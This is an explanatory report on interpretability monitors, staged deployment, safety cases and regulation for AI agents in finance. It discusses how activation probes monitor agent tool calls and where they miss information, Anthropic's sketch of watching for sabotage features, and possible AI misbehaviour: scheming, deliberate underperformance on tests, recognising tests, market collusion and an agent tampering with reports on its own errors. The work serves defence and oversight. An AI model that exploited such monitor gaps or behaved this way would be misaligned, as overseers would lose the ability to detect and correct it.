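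Components may be harder to label in a bot that works with prices instead of text. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) notes that autoencoder components from a market model may represent relationships over time or types of market conditions. A person can read the headlines that activate a component and guess its meaning, but guessing from several hundred price changes is much harder.

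### Monitoring agents before they act

The two analysts have since turned to monitoring AI agents while the agents work. In September 2026 the trade publication Risk.net published a technical paper by Tatsat and Shater with the same title as their 2025 study. In October it published a news story, *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (2026), and a podcast by Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (2026), about the analysts' method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that studies a model's internals.

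The method is probably the one Tatsat and Shater described in a paper that May. Just before an agent acts, their monitor averages the model's internal values over the last 32 tokens and passes them through sparse autoencoders. One probe then predicts whether the agent needs a tool, and another predicts whether its next tool call is low, medium or high risk. Low-risk calls mostly look up information, while high-risk calls include logging in, sending messages to outsiders and running dangerous commands.

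On test data from the same source as the training data, the risk probe was 90.3% accurate for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B. But 88.8% of the calls were low-risk, so a monitor that rated every call low-risk would have been almost as accurate. The detection rate is more informative. The probe caught 49 of 69 high-risk calls (71%) and rated 17 of the 20 it missed as low-risk. It wrongly flagged about 2% of the calls that weren't high-risk. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, it caught 61 of 89 high-risk calls (69%).

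A firm that missed three in ten of an agent's high-risk actions would need another control. It usually has one, because software can inspect a tool call after the model writes it and before it runs. Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk levels using groups of keywords, so a filter with the same keywords should reproduce them without reading the model's internals. If only one tool can place trades, the firm can hold each call to that tool until someone approves it.

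The probe for whether a tool is needed has a clearer use, since a filter can't inspect a call that an agent fails to make. For example, a trading agent might quote a share price from memory instead of looking it up. In a replay of recorded tasks, GPT-OSS failed to use a tool in 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these failures. But it also raises many false alarms. In the main test, it flagged 23% of the steps that needed no tool.

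These results provide little evidence about agents going rogue, because the tests graded routine tool calls by their likely consequences and did not include agents with hidden goals. The paper's worked financial example consists mainly of looking up earnings dates and company accounts, and includes no trades. The risk probe transferred less well to a different benchmark than the tool-need probe did, and the researchers say that thresholds would need recalibrating for new tools. Ordinary probes on the raw internal values predicted better on the original test data than those using autoencoders, but the researchers prefer autoencoders because a reviewer can see which components led to a warning.

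Where a monitor looks inside the model also matters. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), on AI systems for financial research, tracked 24 autoencoder components that respond to statements about risk. When the model read an important fact about risk in a short document, these components were about 60 times as active as they were for neutral text. In long documents, they were about 30 times as active. But when the model made its decision, the components looked the same whether or not the document contained the fact, even when the fact had changed the model's behaviour.

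A monitor that checked these components only at the decision point would have missed information that affected the decision. The model may have carried that information forward in a form the autoencoders didn't capture, since they explained only 65–78% of the variance in the internal values. Tatsat and Shater's monitor also reads the model just before it acts, but it uses different components and may not have this weakness. A firm should test for it by planting a decisive fact early in a long document.

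### What regulators require

Market rules deal mainly with controls. US Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers and dealers with direct access to exchanges, including when they trade with their own money. According to the SEC's order against Knight, the rule requires controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. The firm must also document the controls and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule.

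The EU's rules for algorithmic trading firms, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, are more detailed. A firm must test an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it, in an environment separate from live trading. The tests must cover unintended behaviour and stressed markets. Before release, the firm must set limits on:

- the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades
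- the price, value and number of its orders
- the size of its positions
- the number of trading venues it uses

RTS 6 requires a firm to check the price and size of each order automatically during trading, and to run real-time monitoring that raises alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every venue.

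Neither rule requires a firm to explain individual forecasts. The closest requirement in RTS 6 is that compliance staff have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. A firm could meet that standard without knowing why the bot gave one order a score of 0.80.

Regulators ask for more understanding of models in their guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from faulty or misused models. In SR 11-7, issued in 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to assess whether a model's design was sound, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with what happened. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, lists interpretability and explainability among the factors a bank may consider when rating a model's complexity. Neither document makes a particular explanation method a condition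 of trading.

Both pieces of guidance were written for banks, so they may not apply to the investment firm. Supervisors revise such guidance, so a bank should confirm which version is in force before relying on either. A bank's model reviewers may want a convincing explanation of the bot's forecasts, but the market rules will still require limits and a kill function however good that explanation is.

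### Releasing the bot in stages

The investment firm can remove the trader's approval gradually. Suppose that the bot places 40 orders a day, averaging £100,000 each. The firm could use these four stages:

| Stage | Set-up | What it adds to an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Historical test | 250 days of data that the model never trained on | Profit or loss after estimated costs |
| Live data without orders | 20 days of current data, with no connection that could send an order | Whether the data arrives on time and the installed software works |
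| Small capped positions | 20 days of £2,000 orders, with a £20,000 loss cap | Real trading costs, and whether the limits work |
| Larger limits | Orders rise in steps to £100,000, and the cap to £1 million | How the bot's own orders move prices |

A historical test of a trading system must use data that was not used to develop it. Deza and colleagues' simple trading rule returned over 6,000% for Autodesk in the training period but lost 11.3% in the test period. An explanation of the model's forecasts could have looked equally sensible in both periods.

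Suppose the bot makes an average of £1,600 a day in the test, with a standard deviation of £12,000. The standard error is 12,000/√250, or about £760, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about £100 to £3,100 a day. The firm should also ask how many versions the analysts tried. If they tested 20 worthless but independent versions, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one would do this well by luck.

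Running on live data can reveal problems that don't show up in historical files, such as mistimed prices or a feed that freezes. The firm should also send test orders through every copy of the router, connected to a simulated exchange, and count the orders that come out. This stage is the most likely to catch a server with old code on it.

Trading with small positions lets the firm measure its actual trading costs. If the historical test assumed a cost of 0.03% per order and the real cost is 0.05%, then at full size the firm would pay an extra 0.02% on £4 million of trades a day, or £800, which is half the expected profit. With 800 orders and a standard deviation of 0.1% in cost per order, the standard error is only about 0.004%, so the firm can measure the difference reliably.

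Twenty days is too short to confirm that the bot is profitable. At full size, the standard error of its average daily profit would be about £2,700, more than the £1,600 a day it is supposed to earn. The firm should use this stage mainly to check how the system works. It should deliberately submit an oversized order to see whether the limit rejects it, and use the kill function while real orders are waiting on the exchange. The trader no longer approves orders at this stage but still watches and can stop the bot.

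Raising the order limits is a separate stage because a £100,000 order may move the price when a £2,000 order would not. The firm could raise order sizes to £10,000, then £30,000, then £100,000, and pause if costs rise faster than expected. The trader should keep watching until the bot has run at full size and the limits have worked. If the model, data feed or exchange changes, the firm should return the bot to an earlier stage.

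### Market conditions the bot has not seen

All four stages could pass without a market crisis, and past data may not include anything similar either. Deza and colleagues mention that during the 2007 crisis, large financial firms saw events 25 standard deviations from their models' average predictions, which suggests the models had badly underestimated how far markets could move.

An explanation is more useful here because it can predict what the bot will do in conditions nobody has recorded. In the earlier example, order-book depth contributed 0.20 to the "buy" score of 0.80. If the order book emptied and that contribution disappeared, the score should fall to about 0.60, below the 0.75 needed to buy. The analysts can test this prediction by giving the bot an artificial empty order book. If the score rises to 0.90 instead, the explanation was valid only for ordinary days, and the firm needs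 a rule that stops the bot when the book is nearly empty.

Gradients can help the analysts find dangerous conditions they wouldn't have thought of. Deza and colleagues' method uses them to search for the input changes that affect a forecast most, which is much quicker than trying inputs at random. Keeping each input within its historical range makes the results believable but leaves out more extreme values, so the firm should also run the search with wider ranges.

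A loss cap would not stop harmful behaviour that is profitable. *The AI explainability barrier is lowering*, a Risk.net opinion piece, reports a concern from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee that trading models might one day collude or manipulate markets "without the human manager's intention or awareness". An explanation could provide an early warning if it showed that a model's orders depended on how other traders reacted to its previous ones. Analysts would then need to simulate a market with several trading models, because testing one model on fixed historical prices doesn't show how other traders react.

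The firm can't check the explanation's predictions about conditions it can't simulate. It is safer to have the bot stop trading and call the trader whenever its inputs move outside the range the firm has tested.

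## Safety cases and legal duties

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long written them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as defensible arguments, so a critic must be able to see and challenge each step.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the agent cannot pay more than £500". Evidence establishes a fact, as would a log of the payment software rejecting every larger test payment. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim, for example that the live software uses the same limit as the tested copy. Many cases also record defeaters,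 which are reasons that a step might fail. If an administrator can change the limit without telling anyone, the case should record that as a defeater and state whether anyone has dealt with it.

Older safety cases rely on stable designs and known ways of failing. Lee and colleagues explain that developers often discover what an AI model can do only after training it, and that a vendor may make updates that the buyer doesn't control. A safety case for an AI system therefore needs an expiry date and a list of changes that would invalidate it sooner.

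### A safety case for the invoice agent

Suppose the company wants its clerk to stop approving small invoices for three months, which would save £5,000 of the clerk's time. Payment software outside the model will reject any payment above £500, any payment to an account that isn't on the approved list, and any payment that would take the day's total above £10,000. Every Friday someone compares the week's payments with the bank statement. If these controls work, a faulty agent can lose at most £50,000 before anyone notices.

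The top claim is that this version of the agent can pay invoices within those limits for three months without the clerk, because the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss from a serious fault. It rests on four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The limits contain the damage | Test payments to the live software that break each limit | The agent's login can edit the approved list |
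| The agent handles ordinary invoices correctly | No wrong payment in 3,000 past invoices that nobody used to develop it | Past invoices contain few attempts at fraud |
| The agent probably has no serious hidden fault | A clean result from a white-box audit, and the audit's record on planted payment faults | The audit misses the kind of fault that the agent has |
| The first three sub-claims stay true | A fixed model version, and a rule that restores the clerk's approval after any change | The vendor updates the model without notice |

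The interpretability finding enters at the third sub-claim. It supports nothing about the payment limits, and very little about accuracy on ordinary invoices.

The largest loss is 10 times the benefit, so the safety case succeeds only if the odds of a fault are below 1/10. With the 10% prior used earlier, the odds are 1/9, which is slightly too high. A clean result from an audit with 70% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate lowers them to 1/27, which is low enough. Alternatively, the company could cut the daily limit to £5,000. The case would then succeed without an audit if the agent could still pay most of the small invoices.

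Before the company relies on the clean result, the auditor should answer several objections:

- **The method might give the same result for any model.** The auditor should show that its output changes when someone randomises the model or trains it on shuffled data.
- **The audited model might differ from the deployed one.** The auditor should test the exact version, with the instructions and tools that it will have at work.
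- **The agent might have behaved well because it recognised a test.** The auditor should repeat the tests with that recognition suppressed, and include real invoices from the company's records.
- **The vendor might have trained the model against the detector.** The vendor should confirm in writing that it didn't.
- **The planted faults might be easier to find than real ones.** No single test answers this, so the case should list it as an open defeater and use a cautious figure for sensitivity.

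The most dangerous defeater, though, is that the limits might fail. If they fail in 1% of cases where the agent is faulty, and the loss is then £4 million, the average loss from a fault rises to about £90,000. For deployment to be justified, the odds of a fault must then be below 1/18. The clean result still meets that threshold, but the audit now needs a sensitivity of at least 55%. If the limits fail in more than about 2% of such cases, the clean result no longer justifies deployment.

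The 10% prior is also open to challenge. If the true figure were 30%, a clean result would leave the odds at 1/7 and the case would fail even with perfect limits. Barrett and colleagues wrote a trial case for a fictional robotics company. Its top claim used a target of 1 in 10,000, and they recorded as a defeater that nobody had derived that number. The invoice company should likewise record the doubt about its prior as a defeater.

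### Published designs

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) contains the earliest design for an interpretability argument. A pattern is a reusable piece of argument that engineers fill in for their own system. This pattern's top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in a given context. To support it, engineers must show that they chose the right explanation method and format for the time, setting and audience.

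*Ethical Assurance* (2021), which discusses the pattern, says the first step is to ask why the project needs interpretability. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, gives two answers. A project may be legally required to explain accidents afterwards, or it may need to predict a model's behaviour because it cannot allow an accident. The invoice company has the second need if it drops the clerk's approval. An explanation that helps an accountant reconstruct a wrong payment afterwards could satisfy the pattern for the first need without helping the company predict the model's behaviour.

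"Sufficiently interpretable" is therefore a much weaker claim than "safe". *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) similarly finds explanation methods valuable as part of a larger safety argument but insufficient by themselves to assure safety.

In 2024 Anthropic published a far more ambitious argument, as one of three sketches for models that might be capable of causing a catastrophe and of undermining their own safety tests. In the interpretability sketch, a hypothetical developer would:

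1. Train sparse autoencoders on every layer of the model.
2. Find features related to sabotage, such as deception or an intention to carry out a harmful plan, with the help of a weaker model that is unlikely to deceive anyone.
3. Monitor those features in use, end any session in which one of high concern becomes active, and withdraw the model if this happens more than a handful of times.
4. Steer the model to believe that nobody is monitoring it, and check that its behaviour and test scores don't change.

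The developer would then have to show that the method works. In the sketch, the developer tests the features on three models with planted misalignment. Features of concern activate whenever these models misbehave and stay inactive in harmless situations, and switching them off prevents the harm. In a separate game, one team builds misaligned models and tries to get them past the whole procedure, while another team tries to catch them. The developer never uses the features in training.

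All these results are hypothetical. Anthropic wrote them to show what evidence a developer would need, and it says none of the three sketches fully addresses the risk of sabotage. Even perfect results on three planted models would give a 95% lower bound on sensitivity of only 37%, although the game could include more cases.

Anthropic also doubted that a clear set of alarming features exists. A feature for harmful plans could activate when a model writes about a fictional villain. The later findings on Claude Mythos Preview support this doubt, since the same feature could precede either a harmful action or a refusal. The autoencoder may also have no feature for a rare fault. The sketch proposes measuring how few training examples can plant a backdoor, then training the autoencoder on enough data to learn a feature that rare. Anthropic accepts that this could require an impractical amount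 of data.

Its second sketch assumes that the model may be malicious and limits what it can do. The chance of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model is

P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe | misaligned)

The interpretability sketch is meant to catch harmful reasoning before it leads to harm, while the second sketch lowers the second factor with trusted monitors and restricted uses. The invoice agent's payment limits are an example of the second approach. Anthropic expects real cases to combine several approaches, which makes sense because a limit can still contain a fault that an audit misses.

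In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) because it lacked two abilities that scheming would require: stealth and an understanding of its own situation. The argument relied on behavioural tests and needed no interpretability findings. Barrett and others reviewed it in April 2026 and concluded that the tests gave only weak support to the stronger claims.

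Barrett and colleagues list several of the unresolved defeaters in their August paper. The human scores used for comparison were noisy, and the comparison could reverse on two of five tasks. The tests had no protection against a model that underperformed on purpose. Both halves of the argument relied on the same kind of substitute task, so one flaw could undermine both.

The top claim covered use inside Google, under Google's own oversight, which a customer who buys the model doesn't get. The reviewers also took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while the fictional robotics company could accept at most $10 million. The invoice company could lose £4 million without contradicting the claim. Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply safety cases written for customers that state the conditions under which each claim holds, as makers of safety-critical components already do. The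 invoice company could use such a case for its third sub-claim, but would still have to test its own payment limits.

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 requiring safety cases for frontier training. A case written before training can't include interpretability findings about the finished model. It could use findings from earlier models, or from copies saved partway through training, but the developer would have to argue that they still apply. Such a case would probably depend more on isolation, monitoring and rules for stopping the run.

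### Assessing whether the decision-maker understands the case

The person who signs a company's safety case may not understand it, even when it is thorough. Barrett and colleagues argue that this is becoming more likely, because firms are in a hurry and AI systems can now write documents that look coherent. They want decision-makers to show that they understand the decision, the reasons for choosing it over the alternatives, the system in its setting, and the safety argument.

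For each one, the decision-maker should be able to trace the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict how it would change, challenge it, and say how to revise it. The finance director who signs the invoice agent's case might face these tests:

- **Predict:** What happens if the daily limit rises to £30,000 and the benefit stays the same? The largest loss becomes £150,000, so the odds of a fault must be below 1/30. The clean result leaves them at 1/27, and the case fails.
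- **Challenge:** What is wrong with a report which argues that a 95% accurate probe makes the agent 95% likely to be safe? The report ignores the prior and confuses the probe's accuracy with the audit's sensitivity.

The director doesn't have to understand everything. Barrett and colleagues propose a register that lists what the decision-maker doesn't understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. The director doesn't need to know how a sparse autoencoder works if the decision depends only on the audit's measured sensitivity, but before signing, the director must know whether the agent can edit bank details. Where the director relies on an expert, the register should give the reason for trusting that expert.

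The trial of this method is encouraging but small. Four people took roles at the fictional robotics company over 12 weeks, with support from the method's developer. They first planned to let a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 work throughout the company. After finding defeaters they couldn't answer, they narrowed its use and added controls. They also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in controls and evidence. Writing the statements of understanding exposed gaps in their own knowledge, even though they had helped build the case.

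The tests were not tried on a real decision-maker, so nobody knows whether people who pass them make better decisions. Understanding a safety case also doesn't make the system safe. A director might understand the invoice agent's case perfectly and see that its prior is a guess. This understanding is still useful because the director can then refuse to sign or ask for a lower daily limit.

Barrett and colleagues add that an AI agent might interfere with its own safety case. Because the invoice agent can read mail and query the accounts, someone may be tempted to let it write the weekly summary of its own errors. The company should instead take the evidence of errors from bank records that the agent cannot edit.

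### Evidence about a model and permission to deploy it

Konrad and colleagues accept what they call the open-box principle, which holds that knowing how a system works is relevant to whether people should use it. They reject the open-box fallacy, the stronger demand that such knowledge should decide whether people use it. In their view, findings about a model's internals explain how it works, but whether people may deploy it is a separate question.

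They support this partly by pointing to how societies treat human experts. Hospitals let surgeons operate without understanding how their brains work, relying on exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes and the power to revoke a licence. The comparison is limited because surgeons make largely separate mistakes, whereas every copy of a model has the same hidden fault. Hospitals also have generations of experience with how surgeons fail, while a buyer has little or none with a new model.

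Second, they argue that a model can be good at one task and bad at a very similar one. They cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks, but made them 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer on a task beyond its abilities. Permission should therefore be limited to a particular use. An invoice agent that handles ordinary bills well may mishandle credit notes, so the company should test those separately before including them.

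Knowing about a problem inside a model may also not be enough to fix it. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well hazard information could be detected in a model's internal values and how well the model's behaviour reflected it. An auditor could find that the invoice agent represents a bill as suspicious, and the agent could still pay it.

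The open-box principle fits the small-invoice case well. A person can check each payment against a purchase order, so the company doesn't need to explain the model if it keeps the losses low enough. Even with a favourable finding, the company would need someone in charge and a rule for stopping the agent. For example, the finance director might have to start requiring the clerk's approval again within an hour of a second wrong payment in any month.

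Their scoring rule works less well, because a single missing requirement is enough to withhold permission. If suppliers had no way to challenge a held payment, the agent would fail however small its losses were. That might be right for fairness to suppliers, but it doesn't show how dangerous a hidden fault would be. An audit with 22% sensitivity would also get the same yes-or-no score as one with 92%, though the difference could decide whether an agent with higher limits is safe enough.

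Konrad and colleagues concede that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and that such evidence is necessary where it is the only reliable signal. It could be necessary if the company wanted the agent to make payments of any size, because ordinary checks might not catch a concealed aim in time. Where nobody has a plausible way to check the outputs, Konrad and colleagues would allow a model to advise an accountable person but not to act alone.

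The two papers disagree more about the duties of the person in charge than about interpretability. Konrad and colleagues require the deployment record to name someone responsible. A director who signed the invoice agent's safety case without reading it would meet that requirement but fail every test that Barrett and colleagues propose. Barrett and colleagues' stricter standard seems better for a decision to remove supervision, because the director is the last person who will check the reasoning before the agent starts paying invoices.

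### What the law requires

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include those for hiring and for judging whether individuals deserve credit. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't include paying suppliers or trading with a firm's own money, so these duties probably don't apply to the invoice agent or the trading bot. They would apply to a model that rejects job applicants or scores people for loans. Three articles matter most:

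| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Deployers must be able to interpret the system's output and use it properly |
| 14, human oversight | People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, including by overriding or stopping it |
| 86, explanation of decisions | People whom certain decisions significantly harm can ask for the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

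According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so the delay may not cover it.

Article 14 of the Act comes closest to mentioning interpretability. It requires that overseers can interpret the output correctly, and gives interpretation tools as an example of what may help them. These tools support human oversight, and a favourable finding doesn't remove the duty to provide it. A lender would find it very hard to justify running a high-risk credit model with nobody able to step in, although the Act doesn't require a person to approve every decision.

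An explanation under Article 86 also differs from an explanation of a neural network. A lender could give a rejected loan applicant an accurate account of the model's role and the main reasons for the rejection without anyone having examined the model's internal values. Feature attribution might help the lender write that account, if the lender has checked that the attribution is faithful.

The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the invoice agent. Developers have had to document these models since August 2025, and those with the most capable ones must also test for and reduce systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm). A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. Developers who sign it agree to explain why a model's systemic risks are acceptable and to describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail,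 much like a safety case with defeaters. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories must also make a board or similar body responsible for assurance that their risk management is adequate.

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI act has required large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on their risk assessments when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the California act and the EU duties. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around oversight.

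Other American rules concern decisions about individuals. Konrad and colleagues point out that federal credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. New York City bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a recent bias audit, a public summary and notice to candidates, but gives rejected candidates no real way to challenge the result. The audit doesn't require access to the model's internals.

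None of these EU, California, New York or federal rules requires a developer to examine a model's internals, and none accepts a favourable interpretability finding as sufficient. The credit rules come closest to requiring an explanation, but they ask for the reasons behind one decision rather than evidence that the model has no hidden fault. The value of Illinois's audit law to a buyer depends on what the auditors must examine. An auditor who only confirmed that a developer had followed its own policy would have no evidence about the model's internals. For the trading bot, market rules on limits and kill functions matter more than any of these laws.

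### What outside auditors need

A company that relies on a vendor's interpretability finding needs someone independent to check it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. Each level includes the access below it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
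|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs, outputs, written reasoning, and versions without safety training | Outline of the training data, system prompt, and safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and the probabilities of output tokens | Evaluation methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All internal values and gradients, and custom training methods | Detailed training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

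The EU code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it. Charnock and colleagues believe that AL1 is the minimum under the code, that AL2 matches the current state of the art and that AL3 goes beyond it. They accept that others may read the code differently.

An auditor with AL1 access can test whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour, but can't check a claim about its internal values. At AL2, the auditor can plant faults by fine-tuning copies of the model and measure how many of them a black-box audit catches. The auditor needs the copies' internal values, which come with AL3, to score a probe or an autoencoder on them. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models.

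Even AL3 may not be enough, because it was designed for tests of dangerous capabilities. To repeat an interpretability finding, an auditor would also need the vendor's probe or autoencoder, the examples used to train it, the labels on its components, and the threshold for an alarm. Without the threshold, for instance, the auditor couldn't measure how often the vendor's method raises false alarms.

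A deadline of 20 business days also leaves little time, even for a small team, to plant new faults, run a blind audit and investigate the alarms. It gives one person about 160 hours, the same as the UK AI Security Institute's auditors had in the unsuccessful first phase of their exercise. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

Vendors have reasons to refuse deep access, because an evaluator could leak trade secrets or learn how to get around safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving access through an interface on the developer's servers, so that the model's weights stay there. They also suggest accounts that expire and logs of what each evaluator does. A vendor's internal auditors could see more with less risk of leaks. Gomez and colleagues would give them access to policies, internal reports, staff interviews and technical records, but warn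 that in-house teams may be less independent.

Gomez and colleagues also expect model audits to go out of date faster than audits of the surrounding systems and management. The invoice company should therefore have the auditor return after each update, or restore the clerk's approval until the auditor has done so. If the vendor won't give an auditor enough access to check the finding, the company should leave the finding out of the calculation and keep the daily limit at £5,000.
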